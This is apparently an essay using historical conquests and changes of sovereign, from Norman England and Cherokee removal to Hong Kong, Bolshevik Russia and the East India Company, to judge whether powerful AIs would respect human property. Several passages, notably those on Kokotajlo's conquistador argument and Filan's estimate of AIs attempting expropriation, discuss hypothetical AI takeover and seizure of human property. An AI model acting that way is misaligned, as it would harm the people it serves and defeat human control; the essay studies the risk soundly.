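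Mexican landowners in California came under the same system with better documents. Under the 1848 treaty that ended the Mexican-American War, their property was to be "inviolably respected". But Mexican grants often had vague boundaries, and the gold rush brought thousands of settlers who wanted the land. In the Land Act of 1851, Congress gave anyone with a Spanish or Mexican grant two years to bring proof of title before a commission. Land that wasn't claimed in time became public.

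Claimants brought 813 cases and eventually won 604 of them, nearly three quarters, so most claims legally survived the change of sovereign. But either side could appeal as far as the Supreme Court, and owners waited about seventeen years on average for the final document. In the meantime, squatters occupied the land, lawyers took part of it as payment, and owners borrowed at very high rates. At 3 per cent a month, which was not unusual in California in the 1850s, a debt doubles in two years. Many families lost their ranches even though they won their cases. Congress did not confiscate the land, but it required owners to prove their title, which could cost nearly as much as the land was worth.

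Native Californians had occupied villages on many of these grants, with some protection under Mexican law. Hardly anyone filed claims for them, and American courts later decided that their rights had lapsed. Their population fell from around 150,000 in the 1840s to about 30,000 in 1870, through disease, starvation and killings by settlers and militias. The American government let the conquered Mexican landowners go to court for decades, while people killed Native Californians with little fear of punishment.

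### Tasmania

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi calls the British colonisation of Tasmania the most plausible case he knows of in which total expropriation clearly served the conquerors' interests. It is the worst expropriation of land among the cases considered here. The British signed no treaty and recognised no Aboriginal title. They granted the grasslands to settlers, who wanted them for sheep and had convicts to do the work, so Aboriginal people had nothing the settlers needed except the land.

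The fighting was worst from the mid-1820s to the early 1830s. Historians estimate that roughly 600 to 900 Aboriginal people and more than 200 colonists died. The governor declared martial law in 1828, and two years later he sent about 2,200 men in a long line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people. Most of the survivors, around 200 people, were exiled to Flinders Island, off Tasmania's north-east coast. By 1847, when the government moved them again, 47 were left.

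Assadi is wrong to say that negotiation in Tasmania was impossible because there were no authorities to negotiate with. A government agent, George Augustus Robinson, spent several years travelling among the Aboriginal bands and persuading them to leave. The historian Henry Reynolds has argued that they left under a spoken agreement. In 1846 a group of the exiles petitioned Queen Victoria and described themselves as free people who had given up their country on agreed terms. If Reynolds is right, Tasmania was partly a case of broken promises.

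Assadi also compares the Tasmanians to humans of half a million years ago, which few archaeologists would now accept. Assadi told Filan that the Tasmanians are "basically extinct", but Tasmania still has an Aboriginal community, which descends largely from women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait. In the 2021 census, about 30,000 people in the state identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander, though not all of them have Tasmanian ancestry. Colonists were already calling the Tasmanians extinct in 1876, when a woman named Truganini died and newspapers called her the last of her people.

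### Comparing the cases

| Case | Gap in strength | Shared legal order beforehand | Needed as workers? | Law | Land | Lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 630s | Small | No | Yes | Tax system largely kept | Farmers kept it; royal estates lost | Most survived |
| North China, 1211–34 | Large in battle | No | Yes, once the court chose to tax | Partly kept | Mixed | Enormous losses |
| Mexico, from 1519 | Moderate; native allies decisive | No | Yes | Local councils and some noble rights kept | Some kept at first; much lost as villages emptied | Most died, mainly of disease |
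| England, from 1066 | Small | Partly | Peasants yes, landlords no | Kept | Old landholders left with 4 to 8 per cent by value | Most survived, with many deaths in the north |
| Cherokees, 1830s | Very large | Yes, by treaty | No | Treaties broken | Nearly all eastern land lost | About a quarter of those removed died |
| Reservations, 1887–1934 | Very large | Yes, by treaty | No | Tribal ownership broken up | Nearly two thirds lost | No war of conquest in this period |
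| Mexican owners in California, from 1848 | Large | No, but a treaty promise at annexation | Little | Titles recognised after proof | Most claims upheld; much land lost anyway | Most survived |
| Tasmania, 1803–47 | Very large | No | No | No rights recognised | Nearly all lost | Most died; a community survives |

Assadi thinks conquerors tend to expropriate more when the gap in sophistication between the two sides is larger. The extreme cases in the table give this some support, but England doesn't fit. The Normans had no great advantage over the English, yet they took nearly all the land worth having. Whether the conquerors needed the conquered people's labour is a somewhat better guide. Iraqi farmers and English peasants mostly stayed on the land, while English landlords, Cherokees and Tasmanians lost it. England is the most useful comparison because the same conquerors, with the same army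 and law, treated two groups differently.

With only eight cases, we can't reliably separate the two causes, because the gap in strength was largest where the newcomers also wanted land and had other workers. In Mexico, the Spaniards depended on native labour, but this did little to keep the workers alive.

Assadi puts more weight on whether the two sides started out in the same property system. He thinks Tasmania is a poor guide to AI partly because the two sides there did not, whereas humans and AIs would have traded under one law for a long time. The American cases count against this to some extent. The Cherokees had decades of treaties and a Supreme Court ruling, and Mexican landowners became American citizens with access to every court, but this was not enough to protect their property. Assadi could reply that the Cherokees never really belonged to the system because Georgia had barred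 them as witnesses in its courts, and that is largely true. But they lost what standing they had when a stronger party found it inconvenient, and human owners would have to worry about the same thing.

### What the conquests suggest about AI

Kokotajlo wrote about the conquistadors to answer people who think an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over. Cortés landed with roughly a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured the emperor in an ambush and ruled through him for months. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men, though his opponents sometimes had more cannon. Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes conquer very large regions with technology and cunning that are "not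 that much better", even while its members are fighting one another.

He anticipates the charge of cherry-picking. He argues that three such conquests by people from one small corner of Europe, within a few decades, can hardly be a coincidence. He adds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spanish had not failed against a long list of similar targets. He also says he had never heard of Afonso when he began writing, but predicted that a third case would exist and then found it.

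That is a real test, though a fairly easy one, because Kokotajlo was looking for a success. Someone looking for failures could have found the Ming fleets that beat the Portuguese off the coast of China in 1521 and 1522, or the last independent Maya kingdom, which held out until 1697. Kokotajlo took seriously one objection, that epidemics explained much of the conquerors' success. He added a caveat limiting his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

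If he is right, a takeover is easier than many people assume, but that doesn't settle what the winners would do with everyone's property. In Mexico, one of his main examples, Moctezuma's daughter ended up with the income of a town.

Assadi replies to this second step by arguing that total expropriation and genocide were rare, even when the conquerors had much better technology. The Spanish left some lands with native owners, the Mongols delegated and taxed, and some princely families in British India kept their estates until after independence. When Filan brought up Roman enslavement of defeated peoples, Assadi answered that the Romans didn't take most of the land in Gaul or enslave everyone there, and that a case like Carthage was not typical even of Roman conquests.

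Assadi thinks Cherokee removal was a mistake even judged by the conquerors' own interests. Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy was to teach Indians intensive farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could give up the rest. Assadi thinks this was working until white settlers moved onto Cherokee land and Andrew Jackson chose to break the treaties. Other tribes then had good reason to distrust American promises, which in his view made later wars longer and more expensive. He concludes that we can learn little about AI risk from Jackson's policy, because the usual argument for that risk is about what it would be rational for an AI to do.

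Whether removal was irrational depends on whose gains and losses we count. Together with the removal of neighbouring tribes, it opened about 25 million acres to settlers, including some of the best cotton land in the country. Georgians who won a plot in the lottery paid almost nothing, while federal taxpayers and soldiers bore most of the burden of later wars in the West. Assadi gives no figures for that burden. Even if the country as a whole lost more than it gained, the people who pushed hardest for removal were better off. The same could happen among AIs if some of them gained from a seizure and the rest had to deal with the damage to trust.

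Filan's main objection is that asking about *total* expropriation, as Assadi does, is too demanding a test. Countries have very often taken part of what another people owned, and presumably sometimes profited. Assadi agrees. He describes Jefferson's plan as a semi-coerced sale that was economically rational, though not necessarily just. Jefferson wrote in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then be willing to give up land to pay their debts. Even in Assadi's example of a sensible conqueror, then, the weaker side loses about nine tenths of its land. Assadi also accepts that if humans deny AIs rights and end up fighting them, we could finish "like the Cherokees or something", with less than we were supposed to get but not nothing.

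The two men also disagree about whether a first violation would spread. Filan imagines many AIs, each with perhaps a 0.5 per cent chance of trying to expropriate humans even though it would be unwise, and suggests that after one had done it the others would have less reason to hold back. If there were 200 of them and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would try is

$$1-0.995^{200}\approx 0.63.$$

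Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, but he answers that other AIs might police the offender to protect the system, as the United States should have policed settlers on Cherokee land. Filan points out that the offenders then included the president, so it is hard to see who would have policed them.

Much of this dispute depends on which conquests one picks. Kokotajlo needed cases in which a small force won, so he found conquerors who relied on local allies and had to leave much of local society intact. Assadi mostly draws on empires that lived by taxing farmers, for which mass seizure would have been foolish. If we sampled settler colonies instead, we would find that conquerors took far more land. Surviving records also bias the sample, because a people who kept land usually appear in later tax rolls and lawsuits, while a small group that settlers wiped out may not appear anywhere.

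How much property the conquered appear to have kept also depends on when one stops counting. The Cherokees looked like a success for Jefferson's policy in 1825, and most of the loss of land in Mexico came after 1530. It also depends on whose property one counts. Most people stayed on their farms after the Norman conquest, even though nearly all the land, by value, changed hands.

The conquerors and the conquered in these cases were all human, so a Spaniard could marry an Aztec princess and inherit through her, and an Iraqi landholder could convert to Islam and join the new elite. Epidemics greatly helped the conquerors in the Americas, and AIs would not necessarily have a similar advantage. The first difference suggests that humans would fare worse under AIs than the conquered did in these cases, and the second suggests that they would fare better, but it is hard to say which is larger.

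Assadi thinks humans are most at risk if a separate and very powerful society of AIs suddenly confronts them, and safer if AIs join the economy gradually. Most of the conquests he and Kokotajlo discuss began as meetings between strangers, so they are better evidence about the sudden case than the gradual one. The closest parallel to the gradual case is probably the Cherokees, who traded, signed treaties and went to court with the Americans for decades while the balance of power moved steadily against them.

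## What happens to property and debts when one state replaces another?

Many conquerors left private rights in place as a matter of policy, and lawyers eventually made this a rule. Under the doctrine of acquired rights, private rights gained under an old sovereign continue under the new one, so a change of sovereign doesn't by itself cancel a deed, a mortgage or a lease. The new sovereign may still change the law afterwards. The doctrine also gives much less protection to the old government's creditors.

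### Acquired rights in the courts

When the French island of Grenada surrendered to the British in 1762, its inhabitants got the terms that Britain had already granted to Martinique. *The Case of the Island of Grenada*, the record of a later lawsuit in the Court of King's Bench, prints the islanders' requests beside the British answers. The islanders asked to keep their laws and property of every kind. The British agreed to the request about property, but let them keep their laws only until the king decided otherwise.

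In 1764 the king imposed a duty of 4.5 per cent on Grenada's exports. A planter named Campbell sued the collector, William Hall, to get his money back. In *Campbell v. Hall* (1774), the chief justice, Lord Mansfield, held that a conquered country's laws stay in force until the conqueror changes them, and that the king could change them without asking Parliament. Campbell won anyway, because the king had promised Grenada a representative assembly before he imposed the duty, and so had given up the power to tax the island by decree. Campbell was therefore protected by a promise of political representation rather than by his title to his plantation, and representation is the kind of right that people lose when they lose power.

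Half a century later, in *Forbes v Cochrane and Cockburn* (1824), a judge repeated that the old law of a conquered country prevails until the king alters it. But the English court refused to enforce the claim of the slaveowner who brought the case, even though Spanish law had made the slaves his property. They had escaped from Spanish East Florida to a British warship, and another judge held that they became free as soon as they boarded it outside Florida's waters.

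The U.S. Supreme Court stated the doctrine more generously in *United States v. Percheman* (1833). In 1815 the Spanish governor of East Florida had granted Juan Percheman 2,000 acres for helping to defend St Augustine. Spain ceded Florida to the United States in a treaty of 1819, and American land commissioners rejected Percheman's claim because nobody had shown them a survey. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for Percheman. He wrote that even a conqueror rarely does more than "displace the sovereign and assume dominion over the country". He reasoned that the king of Spain could cede only what belonged to him, and the king had already granted this land to Percheman. Marshall thought the title would have been good even if the treaty had never mentioned private property.

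Marshall had not extended this rule to everyone. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), he acknowledged that conquerors usually leave private property alone, but held that American Indians had just a right to occupy their land, which they could transfer only to the government. So Percheman had full ownership under a grant that was barely three years old when Spain signed the treaty, while tribes that had held their land for generations did not. The doctrine protects only people whose rights the new sovereign's courts recognize as property.

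An international court applied the doctrine to farms in western Poland. Before the First World War, Prussia had settled Germans there to make the region less Polish. The settlers bought farms from the state for a regular rent, and became full owners only after a formal conveyance called *Auflassung*. When Poland acquired the region, it accepted the titles of 17,240 settlers who had completed this step before the armistice of November 1918. It registered its own treasury as the owner of the remaining farms and began evicting the settlers.

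The Permanent Court of International Justice's 1923 *German Settlers* opinion (*Colons allemands en Pologne*) found against Poland. German civil law still applied in the region, and the judges saw no sense in keeping a law while cancelling the rights people had acquired under it. Prussia's political purpose in selling the farms did not change this. But the judges declined to say when a state may cancel private rights by law. They relied instead on a treaty in which Poland had promised all its nationals equal treatment. The evictions violated that promise because they singled out the settlers. Poland had already evicted many of them, and in 1924 it agreed to pay compensation instead of giving back the farms.

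The Hague Regulations of 1907 on land warfare cover the earlier stage, when an army occupies territory that its state has not acquired. Article 43 requires the occupier to respect the laws in force "unless absolutely prevented", and article 46 forbids it to confiscate private property. Article 53 lets it seize privately owned weapons, vehicles and communications equipment, but it must return them and pay compensation when peace comes. Germany had accepted these rules but plundered occupied Europe on a huge scale between 1939 and 1945. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted German leaders of this plunder, among other crimes, but only after other states had defeated Germany.

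### Claims on the old government

When one state conquers another, a person who owns a mine is in a different legal position from one whom the defeated government owes for a mine's output. Quimbee's *West Rand Central Gold Mining Company, Limited v. The King* describes a company that said Transvaal officials had seized its gold in October 1899, days before war broke out between Britain and the Transvaal. Britain then conquered and annexed the republic, and the company demanded that the Crown return the gold or pay for it. In 1905 an English court rejected the demand, holding that a conqueror may choose which of the defeated state's obligations to take on. Mine owners in the Transvaal kept their mines, but the company had only a claim for its gold against a government that no longer existed.

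Treaties often divide an old state's debts among its successors, and the division depends on bargaining. As the Permanent Court of International Justice noted in the settlers' case, the Treaty of Versailles made Poland take on part of the German and Prussian debt but excused it from the share that had paid for German colonisation. Poland could therefore refuse to repay the lenders who had financed the colonisation scheme, but it had to honour the contracts of the farmers who had bought land through the scheme.

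This gives some support to Alex Imas's view that an ownership stake would be safer than a government cheque. A public pension or a government bond is a claim on the old government, so even a successor that fully followed the doctrine might decline to pay it. The same successor would normally recognise a share in a company.

### Roman-Dutch law under the British

The Dutch East India Company brought the law of Holland, a mixture of Roman law and local custom, to the Cape of Good Hope and coastal Ceylon in the seventeenth century. Britain took the Dutch parts of Ceylon in 1796, and took the Cape for the second and last time in 1806. In 1809 the Netherlands, by then a kingdom under Napoleon's brother Louis, replaced the old law at home with a version of the French civil code. British judges in the two colonies kept applying the old law, which is still the basis of private law in South Africa,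 and parts of it remain in force in Sri Lanka.

The British had more or less promised to keep Dutch law. The terms of surrender at the Cape let the inhabitants keep their property and existing rights, and a 1799 proclamation in Ceylon continued the Dutch laws, subject to later changes. Under the rule in *Campbell v. Hall*, Dutch law would have stayed in force until the British replaced it, even without a promise.

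For a long time nobody had much reason to replace the old law. Britain wanted the Cape mainly as a naval station on the route to India, and few British settlers lived there before 1820. Every farm title, mortgage and will depended on the old law, and the local officials and lawyers knew no other. A new code would have unsettled those titles, mortgages and wills in a colony that Britain mostly wanted to keep quiet. The British kept the old law to make use of what the local officials and lawyers knew, and because replacing it might have provoked the Dutch-speaking landowners.

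The British replaced the parts of the Cape's Roman-Dutch law that they cared about. In 1828 they set up a supreme court on the English model, and English rules on evidence, companies and bankruptcy followed. Slaves had been property under Roman-Dutch law until Parliament abolished slavery in the 1830s. Cape slaveowners received about £1.2 million in compensation, less than half the official valuation, and had to collect it in London, so many sold their claims to agents at a discount. British Guiana, another former Dutch colony, gave up most of its Roman-Dutch law in 1917, when much of its business already followed English practice.

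The survival of Dutch law did not help the Khoekhoe, the herders whose grazing land the Dutch had taken before the British arrived. The British upheld the titles the Dutch had granted. In 1913 the parliament of a newly self-governing South Africa, elected almost entirely by white voters, barred most Africans from buying or renting land outside reserves that covered about 7 per cent of the country. South African courts used Roman-Dutch law before and after the ban, and white farmers' titles were secure.

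### Hong Kong

Britain handed Hong Kong to China on 1 July 1997. The Basic Law, which China had adopted in 1990 as a kind of constitution for the territory, promised that Hong Kong's capitalist system and way of life would stay unchanged for fifty years. The common law would remain in force, existing land leases would continue, and the government would pay the real value of any property it took. The Basic Law also guaranteed freedom of speech and assembly, and set universal suffrage as the ultimate aim for choosing the chief executive and the legislature. The standing committee of China's national legislature kept the final power to interpret the Basic Law.

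By 2026 the promises about business in Hong Kong had largely held. Courts still decided ordinary commercial disputes under the common law, and people could move money freely in and out. In 2025 companies raised more money from new listings there than on any other exchange. Most land leases were due to run out by 2047, which worried banks that lend against flats. So in 2024 the local legislature passed a law that extends most of these leases for another fifty years without a new lump-sum payment.

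The political promises fared much worse. After huge protests in 2019, Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020. The next year it cut the number of directly elected seats in the legislature from 35 out of 70 to 20 out of 90, and required a committee to vet every candidate. In 2024 a court sentenced 45 democrats to between four and ten years in prison for their part in an unofficial primary, and Hong Kong passed a second security law. Several overseas judges left its highest court, and the Democratic Party, once the largest opposition party, voted to dissolve in December 2025.

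For the government's opponents, losing political rights could also mean losing property. Jimmy Lai, a clothing millionaire, founded *Apple Daily*, Hong Kong's best-known pro-democracy newspaper. In May 2021 the authorities froze his shares in its parent company. The next month they froze company funds, and the paper closed within days because it could not pay its staff. A court convicted Lai of national security offences in December 2025 and two months later sentenced him to twenty years in prison. Hong Kong still had a working share register and respected commercial judges throughout, but they did little to protect his property.

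Beijing kept Hong Kong's commercial law even as the territory's economy went from nearly a fifth the size of mainland China's in 1997 to about 2 per cent of it by 2024. This is mildly encouraging for people who expect to become a small part of a vast economy. But the old law remained useful to China throughout, because mainland companies raised foreign money in Hong Kong and foreign investors could have left if its courts had stopped enforcing contracts. We therefore can't infer from this case what China would have done if the law had not been useful.

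### Russia after 1917

The Bolsheviks took power in November 1917 and abolished private ownership of land almost at once, without compensation. They nationalised the banks in December and large-scale industry the following June. In February 1918 they cancelled the state's debts, including all foreign loans, but gave Russians of modest means replacement certificates for domestic bonds worth up to 10,000 roubles.

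In December 1905, during an earlier revolution, the St Petersburg Soviet, a council of workers' deputies, had warned foreign lenders that it would not allow repayment of loans the tsar had taken while at war with his own people. Four months later, French banks helped raise one of the largest loans in Russia's history. By 1914, more than a million French savers held Russian bonds.

Output collapsed under the policies later called War Communism. The economic historian Alec Nove put industrial production in 1921 at 31 per cent of its 1913 level, and large-scale industrial production at 21 per cent. Assadi's claim to Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent therefore fits large-scale industry but overstates the fall for industry as a whole. Farm output fell to about 60 per cent of its earlier level, and coal production fell from 29 million tonnes to 9 million. In their 2011 reconstruction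 of Russia's national income, Andrei Markevich and Mark Harrison found that income per head was about 18 per cent below its 1913 level in 1917 and less than half its 1913 level by 1919.

The attack on property was not the only cause of all this. Russia had been fighting Germany since 1914, and in the civil war that followed, the government lost its main coalfields and oilfields for long periods. The Allies also blockaded the country. Still, peasants who expected officials to take their surplus planted less, as Olson's account of bandits would predict. The recovery after 1921 is further evidence that the policy did serious damage, although the return of peace also helped.

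In March 1921, facing peasant revolts and a mutiny at the Kronstadt naval base, Lenin replaced requisitioning with a tax in kind and let peasants sell what was left. The government soon legalised private trade and leased many small businesses to private operators, while keeping large industry, the banks and foreign trade for itself. By 1926, industrial output had returned to about its 1913 level.

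The old owners gained almost nothing from this retreat. The civil code of 1922 recognised a limited right of private property but barred former owners from reclaiming anything the revolution had taken. The government needed people to expect that they could keep what they earned from then on, and it could do this without returning seized factories. Even the limited right was short-lived, as by the early 1930s Stalin had outlawed private trade and forced most peasants onto collective farms.

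Foreign creditors waited much longer. Under an agreement of 1986, Britain compensated its claimants with roughly £45 million of old Russian money that had sat frozen in London since the revolution. Moscow mostly just gave up its claim to that money. In 1997 Russia agreed to pay France $400 million, which came to around $1,300 for each of the more than 300,000 people who had registered claims, and to about 1 per cent of what the bondholders thought they were owed. Even full repayment of the original sum would have been a poor result after 79 years. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, its value in 1918 would have been

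$$\frac{1}{1.05^{79}}\approx 0.02,$$

or 2 centimes for each franc.

### Why some successors paid and others refused

The presence of foreign creditors can't alone explain the difference, because Russia had an enormous number of them. Creditors had influence only if the new government wanted to borrow from them again or feared what they might do. In 1918 the lenders were still at war and were unlikely to lend to the Bolsheviks on any terms, so cancelling the debt saved a great deal of money and had few immediate drawbacks. Foreign troops intervened in the civil war, but in small numbers, and nearly all of them left. When the Soviet government wanted foreign credit in 1922, it offered to discuss the tsar's debts in return for new loans and demanded compensation for the damage done by the intervention, but the talks failed.

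Need for investment is a better guide. China wanted the foreign money that came through Hong Kong, and Lenin allowed private trade again when he needed grain. Both governments protected future investors much more than existing ones. China protected existing investors too, because people deciding whether to bring money to Hong Kong could see how it treated those already there. Lenin could treat the two groups differently, because peasants selling grain in 1922 apparently didn't much care whether savers in Paris had recovered their money.

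Ideology mattered a lot in 1918. A government that only wanted revenue would probably have taxed the factories and left their managers in place. The Bolsheviks considered private ownership of factories an injustice that they meant the revolution to end, and they expected revolutions abroad to overthrow their creditors' governments too. But the Chinese Communist Party, which descends from the same movement, has kept a capitalist legal system in Hong Kong for almost thirty years. Ideology seems to have been decisive mainly when it didn't conflict with something the government urgently wanted.

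The claimants who recovered most had someone to enforce their rights. Percheman could sue the United States in its own courts, where judges were willing to rule against the government and officials were willing to obey. The German settlers had a treaty, the League of Nations and Germany, a large neighbour that took an interest in them. Britain's claimants got paid because the British government was holding Russian money that the Soviet government couldn't reach.

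All of these successors also had to deal with comparably strong states that could lend to them, trade with them or fight them. Under AI dominance, humans might have no access to outside credit to offer and no foreign court to appeal to. The nearest substitute would be other AIs. If AIs set up courts that heard human claims and could rule against powerful AIs, human owners might be in a position like Percheman's. If the courts heard only AIs' claims, humans would be closer to the tribes in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, whose claims never counted as full ownership.

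## What did companies that ruled territory do with existing law and property?

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* correctly points out that the British Raj did not confiscate all property in India. But the East India Company governed British India until 1858, and in Bengal it changed who owned the land while keeping most of the old names. The Hudson's Bay Company also ruled a large territory. A company is a legal person but not a human one. Its owners and staff change, and it exists only because a state recognises it. These two companies are therefore perhaps the closest historical examples of a non-human body governing people under rules it inherited.

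### From tax collector to landowner

The East India Company began in 1600 as a group of London merchants with a royal charter to trade in Asia. Its army won control of Bengal in the battles of Plassey (1757) and Buxar (1764), and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the *diwani*, the right to collect the province's revenue. On paper this made the Company one of the emperor's officials. For several years it left tax collection to Indian deputies, and it struck coins in a Mughal emperor's name until 1835. When its governor Warren Hastings set up new courts in 1772, he told them to apply Hindu law to Hindus and Muslim law to Muslims in matters such as marriage and inheritance.

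The Company kept the old offices but still ruled harshly. A famine killed a huge number of people in Bengal in 1769 and 1770, yet Hastings reported that the Company collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. Many of its officials hoped to go home rich within a few years, which gave them much the same incentives as Olson's ruler who expects to lose power soon.

Under the Mughals, several parties had rights in the same field. Peasants had a customary right to farm it, *zamindars* collected the rent, and the state took most of what they collected. In Regulation II of 1793, the Company's government put the state's usual share at ten-elevenths of what was left after collection costs. The government also acknowledged that nobody had formally declared the landholders owners before, and that they had needed permission to sell their rights or borrow against them.

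The Permanent Settlement of 1793 made the zamindars owners of their estates and fixed their tax for ever. In *Regulation I*, the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, called the assessment "irrevocable", refused any reduction for drought or flood, and promised to auction the land of anyone who fell behind. Suppose an estate brought in 110 rupees, of which the state took 100 and the zamindar kept 10. If rents doubled, he would keep 120, twelve times as much as before. But if a flood cut rents to 90, he would owe 10 more than he had collected.

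Nearly half of the zamindars' land changed hands within seven years, according to Banglapedia's *Revenue Sale Law, 1793*, written by the historian Sirajul Islam. His earlier study, *The Permanent Settlement and the Landed Interest in Bengal* (Islam 1973), covered the dozen families who held just over half of Bengal's land, measured by the tax due on it. It found that several of them lost almost everything, but that the largest, the Burdwan family, lost land mostly on paper. Officials auctioned estates carrying about 3.0 million of the family's 3.3 million rupees of yearly tax. The raja's mother had her officers buy nearly all of them back, and in 1800 the family was still paying about 2.6 million rupees under various names. If the figure of nearly half includes sales like these, it overstates how much land actually changed owners.

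The raja of Dinajpur lost his land at auction. His own managers let his tax arrears build up while keeping rents for themselves, then bought the land cheaply with help from the tax collector's clerks. His estate, which owed about 1.5 million rupees a year in tax, sold for little more than 900,000 rupees. One clerk paid 250 rupees for two lots that the government later confiscated and resold for 12,335, after the raja had died. The raja had held a stronger legal title than any of his ancestors, but people who understood the new auction rules better were able to take his land.

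### What happened to the cultivators

Peasants had no comparable promise from the government. According to Banglapedia's *Permanent Settlement, The*, a regulation of 1799 let zamindars lock up tenants who owed rent and seize their crops and cattle. On this account, peasants with hereditary rights became tenants whom a landlord could evict at will, until laws of 1859 and 1885 restored some protection.

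The economic historian Alexander Nagar argues in *The Myth of Extractive Indian Landlordism* (2026) that this picture is badly wrong. Nagar collected 2,637 records of rents in Bengal between 1790 and 1940. Average rent rose only from about 2.8 rupees an acre in the 1790s to 3.3 in the 1930s, while rice prices rose much faster. By the twentieth century, rents were worth less than a third of their value at the start of the nineteenth. Landlords had granted permanent leases at rents fixed in money, and courts held them to those leases. The tenants could sublet at market rates and keep the difference.

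If Nagar is right, inflation eroded the value of the landlords' property. But his figures cover tenants with permanent rights, not sharecroppers, who often handed over half their crop. The recorded rents may also miss the illegal extra charges that Banglapedia describes. His evidence is strong on what the leases were worth but weaker on what the poorest cultivators paid.

The state kept the company's "irrevocable" promise of a fixed land tax even after the company ended. Nagar notes that the fixed tax lasted until independence in 1947, although the government added a road tax in 1871 that landlords called a breach of promise. East Bengal, by then part of Pakistan, abolished the zamindars' rights in 1950, 157 years after the company made the promise and within three years of the end of British rule.

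### The effects of an abolished system

Elsewhere in India the Company often collected revenue directly from cultivators or from village bodies. Banerjee and Iyer (2005), in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, used this variation to ask whether the landlord system still mattered after India had abolished it. They compared 166 districts, mostly over the years 1956 to 1987, with the equation

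$$y_{it}=c+\alpha_t+\beta\,NL_i+\gamma X_{it}+\varepsilon_{it}.$$

Here $y_{it}$ is an outcome such as the wheat yield in district $i$ in year $t$, and $\alpha_t$ captures whatever affected every district that year. $NL_i$ is the share of the district that was outside landlord control in the late nineteenth century. $X_{it}$ covers rainfall, soil, other geography and the length of British rule, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The main coefficient, $\beta$, is the gap in the outcome between a district with no landlords and one entirely under landlord control.

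Districts without landlords had yields about 16 per cent higher overall and 23 per cent higher for wheat, and their infant mortality was 40 per cent lower. In landlord areas, 21 per cent fewer villages had a primary school and 63 per cent fewer had a high school.

Landlord districts tended to have more rain and deeper soil, and the gap in yields was about the same among 35 districts that bordered a district with the other system. This makes it less likely that the British had simply put landlords in charge of places that would have done badly anyway. Banerjee and Iyer also used the date of conquest as an instrument, because it affected which system a district got but should not otherwise have affected its farms. Between 1820 and 1856, officials who favoured dealing with cultivators or villages had more influence, so most districts conquered in those years were not put under landlords, whatever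 their soil was like. This method gives larger but much less precise estimates. The one for wheat implies that yields roughly doubled without landlords, which is hard to believe, and Banerjee and Iyer treat their simpler comparisons as the benchmark.

Until 1965, 18 years after independence, the gap in total yields was too small to distinguish from chance. Afterwards it was about 20 per cent. Indian governments began spending heavily on new seeds, fertiliser and rural services in this later period. States dominated by landlord districts spent 29 rupees a head on development, against 49 in the others. Banerjee and Iyer suspect that old hostility between landlords and peasants kept people in these areas fighting over land instead of jointly demanding schools and irrigation.

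Other researchers dispute parts of this. *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India* (Kapur and Kim 2006) finds that areas without landlords were already ahead before independence. Lee (2017) finds that land tenure by itself predicts farm success poorly and that the strength of the colonial state predicts it better, since the British had hardly any presence in villages where landlords collected the revenue. When economists used archival records to reclassify the Central Provinces, the farming disadvantage of landlord districts disappeared. The old revenue system probably did have some lasting effect, but its size and cause are uncertain.

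If the original result is right, a property system can affect schools and harvests for decades after its owners have lost their property. But the result doesn't show that the landlords' heirs kept their land. States with many landlord districts passed an average of 6.5 land reforms between 1957 and 1992, compared with 3.5 in the others.

### The Company's shareholders

The Company's own shareholders did much better than the raja of Dinajpur. In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's trade, its original purpose, but left it governing India. In return for the Company's commercial assets, Parliament guaranteed shareholders a dividend of 10.5 per cent a year on £6 million of stock, or £630,000 a year, which Indian taxpayers paid. From 1874 Parliament could buy the shareholders out at £200 for every £100 of stock. It also set aside £2 million of the Company's assets as security.

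After the Indian revolt of 1857, Parliament took the government of India away from the Company too. The Act of 1858 transferred the Company's territory and armies to the Crown, but let people enforce the Company's contracts and debts against the new Secretary of State for India. Shareholders continued to receive their dividend until 1874, when the government redeemed the stock for about £12 million and the Company ceased to exist. British prices had risen only modestly since 1833, so the shareholders' fixed income had kept most of its value, unlike the Bengal landlords' rents.

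For forty years, investors received every payment, though they did no work for the Company and for much of that time had no part in governing India. This is close to what optimists hope will happen to human shareholders. But these investors were mostly well-off people in Britain with friends in Parliament, and some were members themselves, while the people who paid for the dividend had no vote on it. The investors lost control of a company, but the state that protected their property grew stronger.

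When the Raja of Tanjore died without a son in 1855, the East India Company annexed his state and seized his private property. His widow, Kamachee Boye, won her case in Madras, but in 1859 the Privy Council in London reversed the decision, holding that the seizure was an act of state that no court could review. The government later returned much of the property as a favour rather than a legal duty.

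### The Hudson's Bay Company and the Métis

In 1670 Charles II gave the Hudson's Bay Company a trade monopoly and ownership of the land in all the country whose rivers drain into Hudson Bay. This territory, called Rupert's Land, covered more than a third of what is now Canada. The Indigenous nations who lived there had not agreed to the grant. For a long time the Company lacked the soldiers to disturb them, and it had little reason to because it depended on them for furs.

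The Hudson's Bay Company sometimes could not enforce its legal rights. In 1849 a Company court at the Red River Settlement, near modern Winnipeg, tried the trader Pierre-Guillaume Sayer for breaking its trade monopoly. Sayer was Métis, a people descended from Indigenous women and European fur traders. The jury found him guilty, but a large crowd of armed Métis had gathered outside, and the court let him go without punishment. The monopoly stayed in the charter, but Métis traders ignored it from then on.

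Twenty years later the Company agreed to give up Rupert's Land so that Canada could take it over. Canada paid £300,000, and the Company kept the land around its trading posts and a claim to one-twentieth of the fertile belt, which eventually came to about 7 million acres. Nobody consulted the roughly 12,000 people at Red River, most of them Métis. In late 1869 Louis Riel and his followers seized the Company's main fort there and set up their own government. Canada could not easily send troops across the country in winter, so it negotiated. The Manitoba Act of 1870 confirmed existing settlers' land and set aside 1.4 million acres for the children of Métis families.

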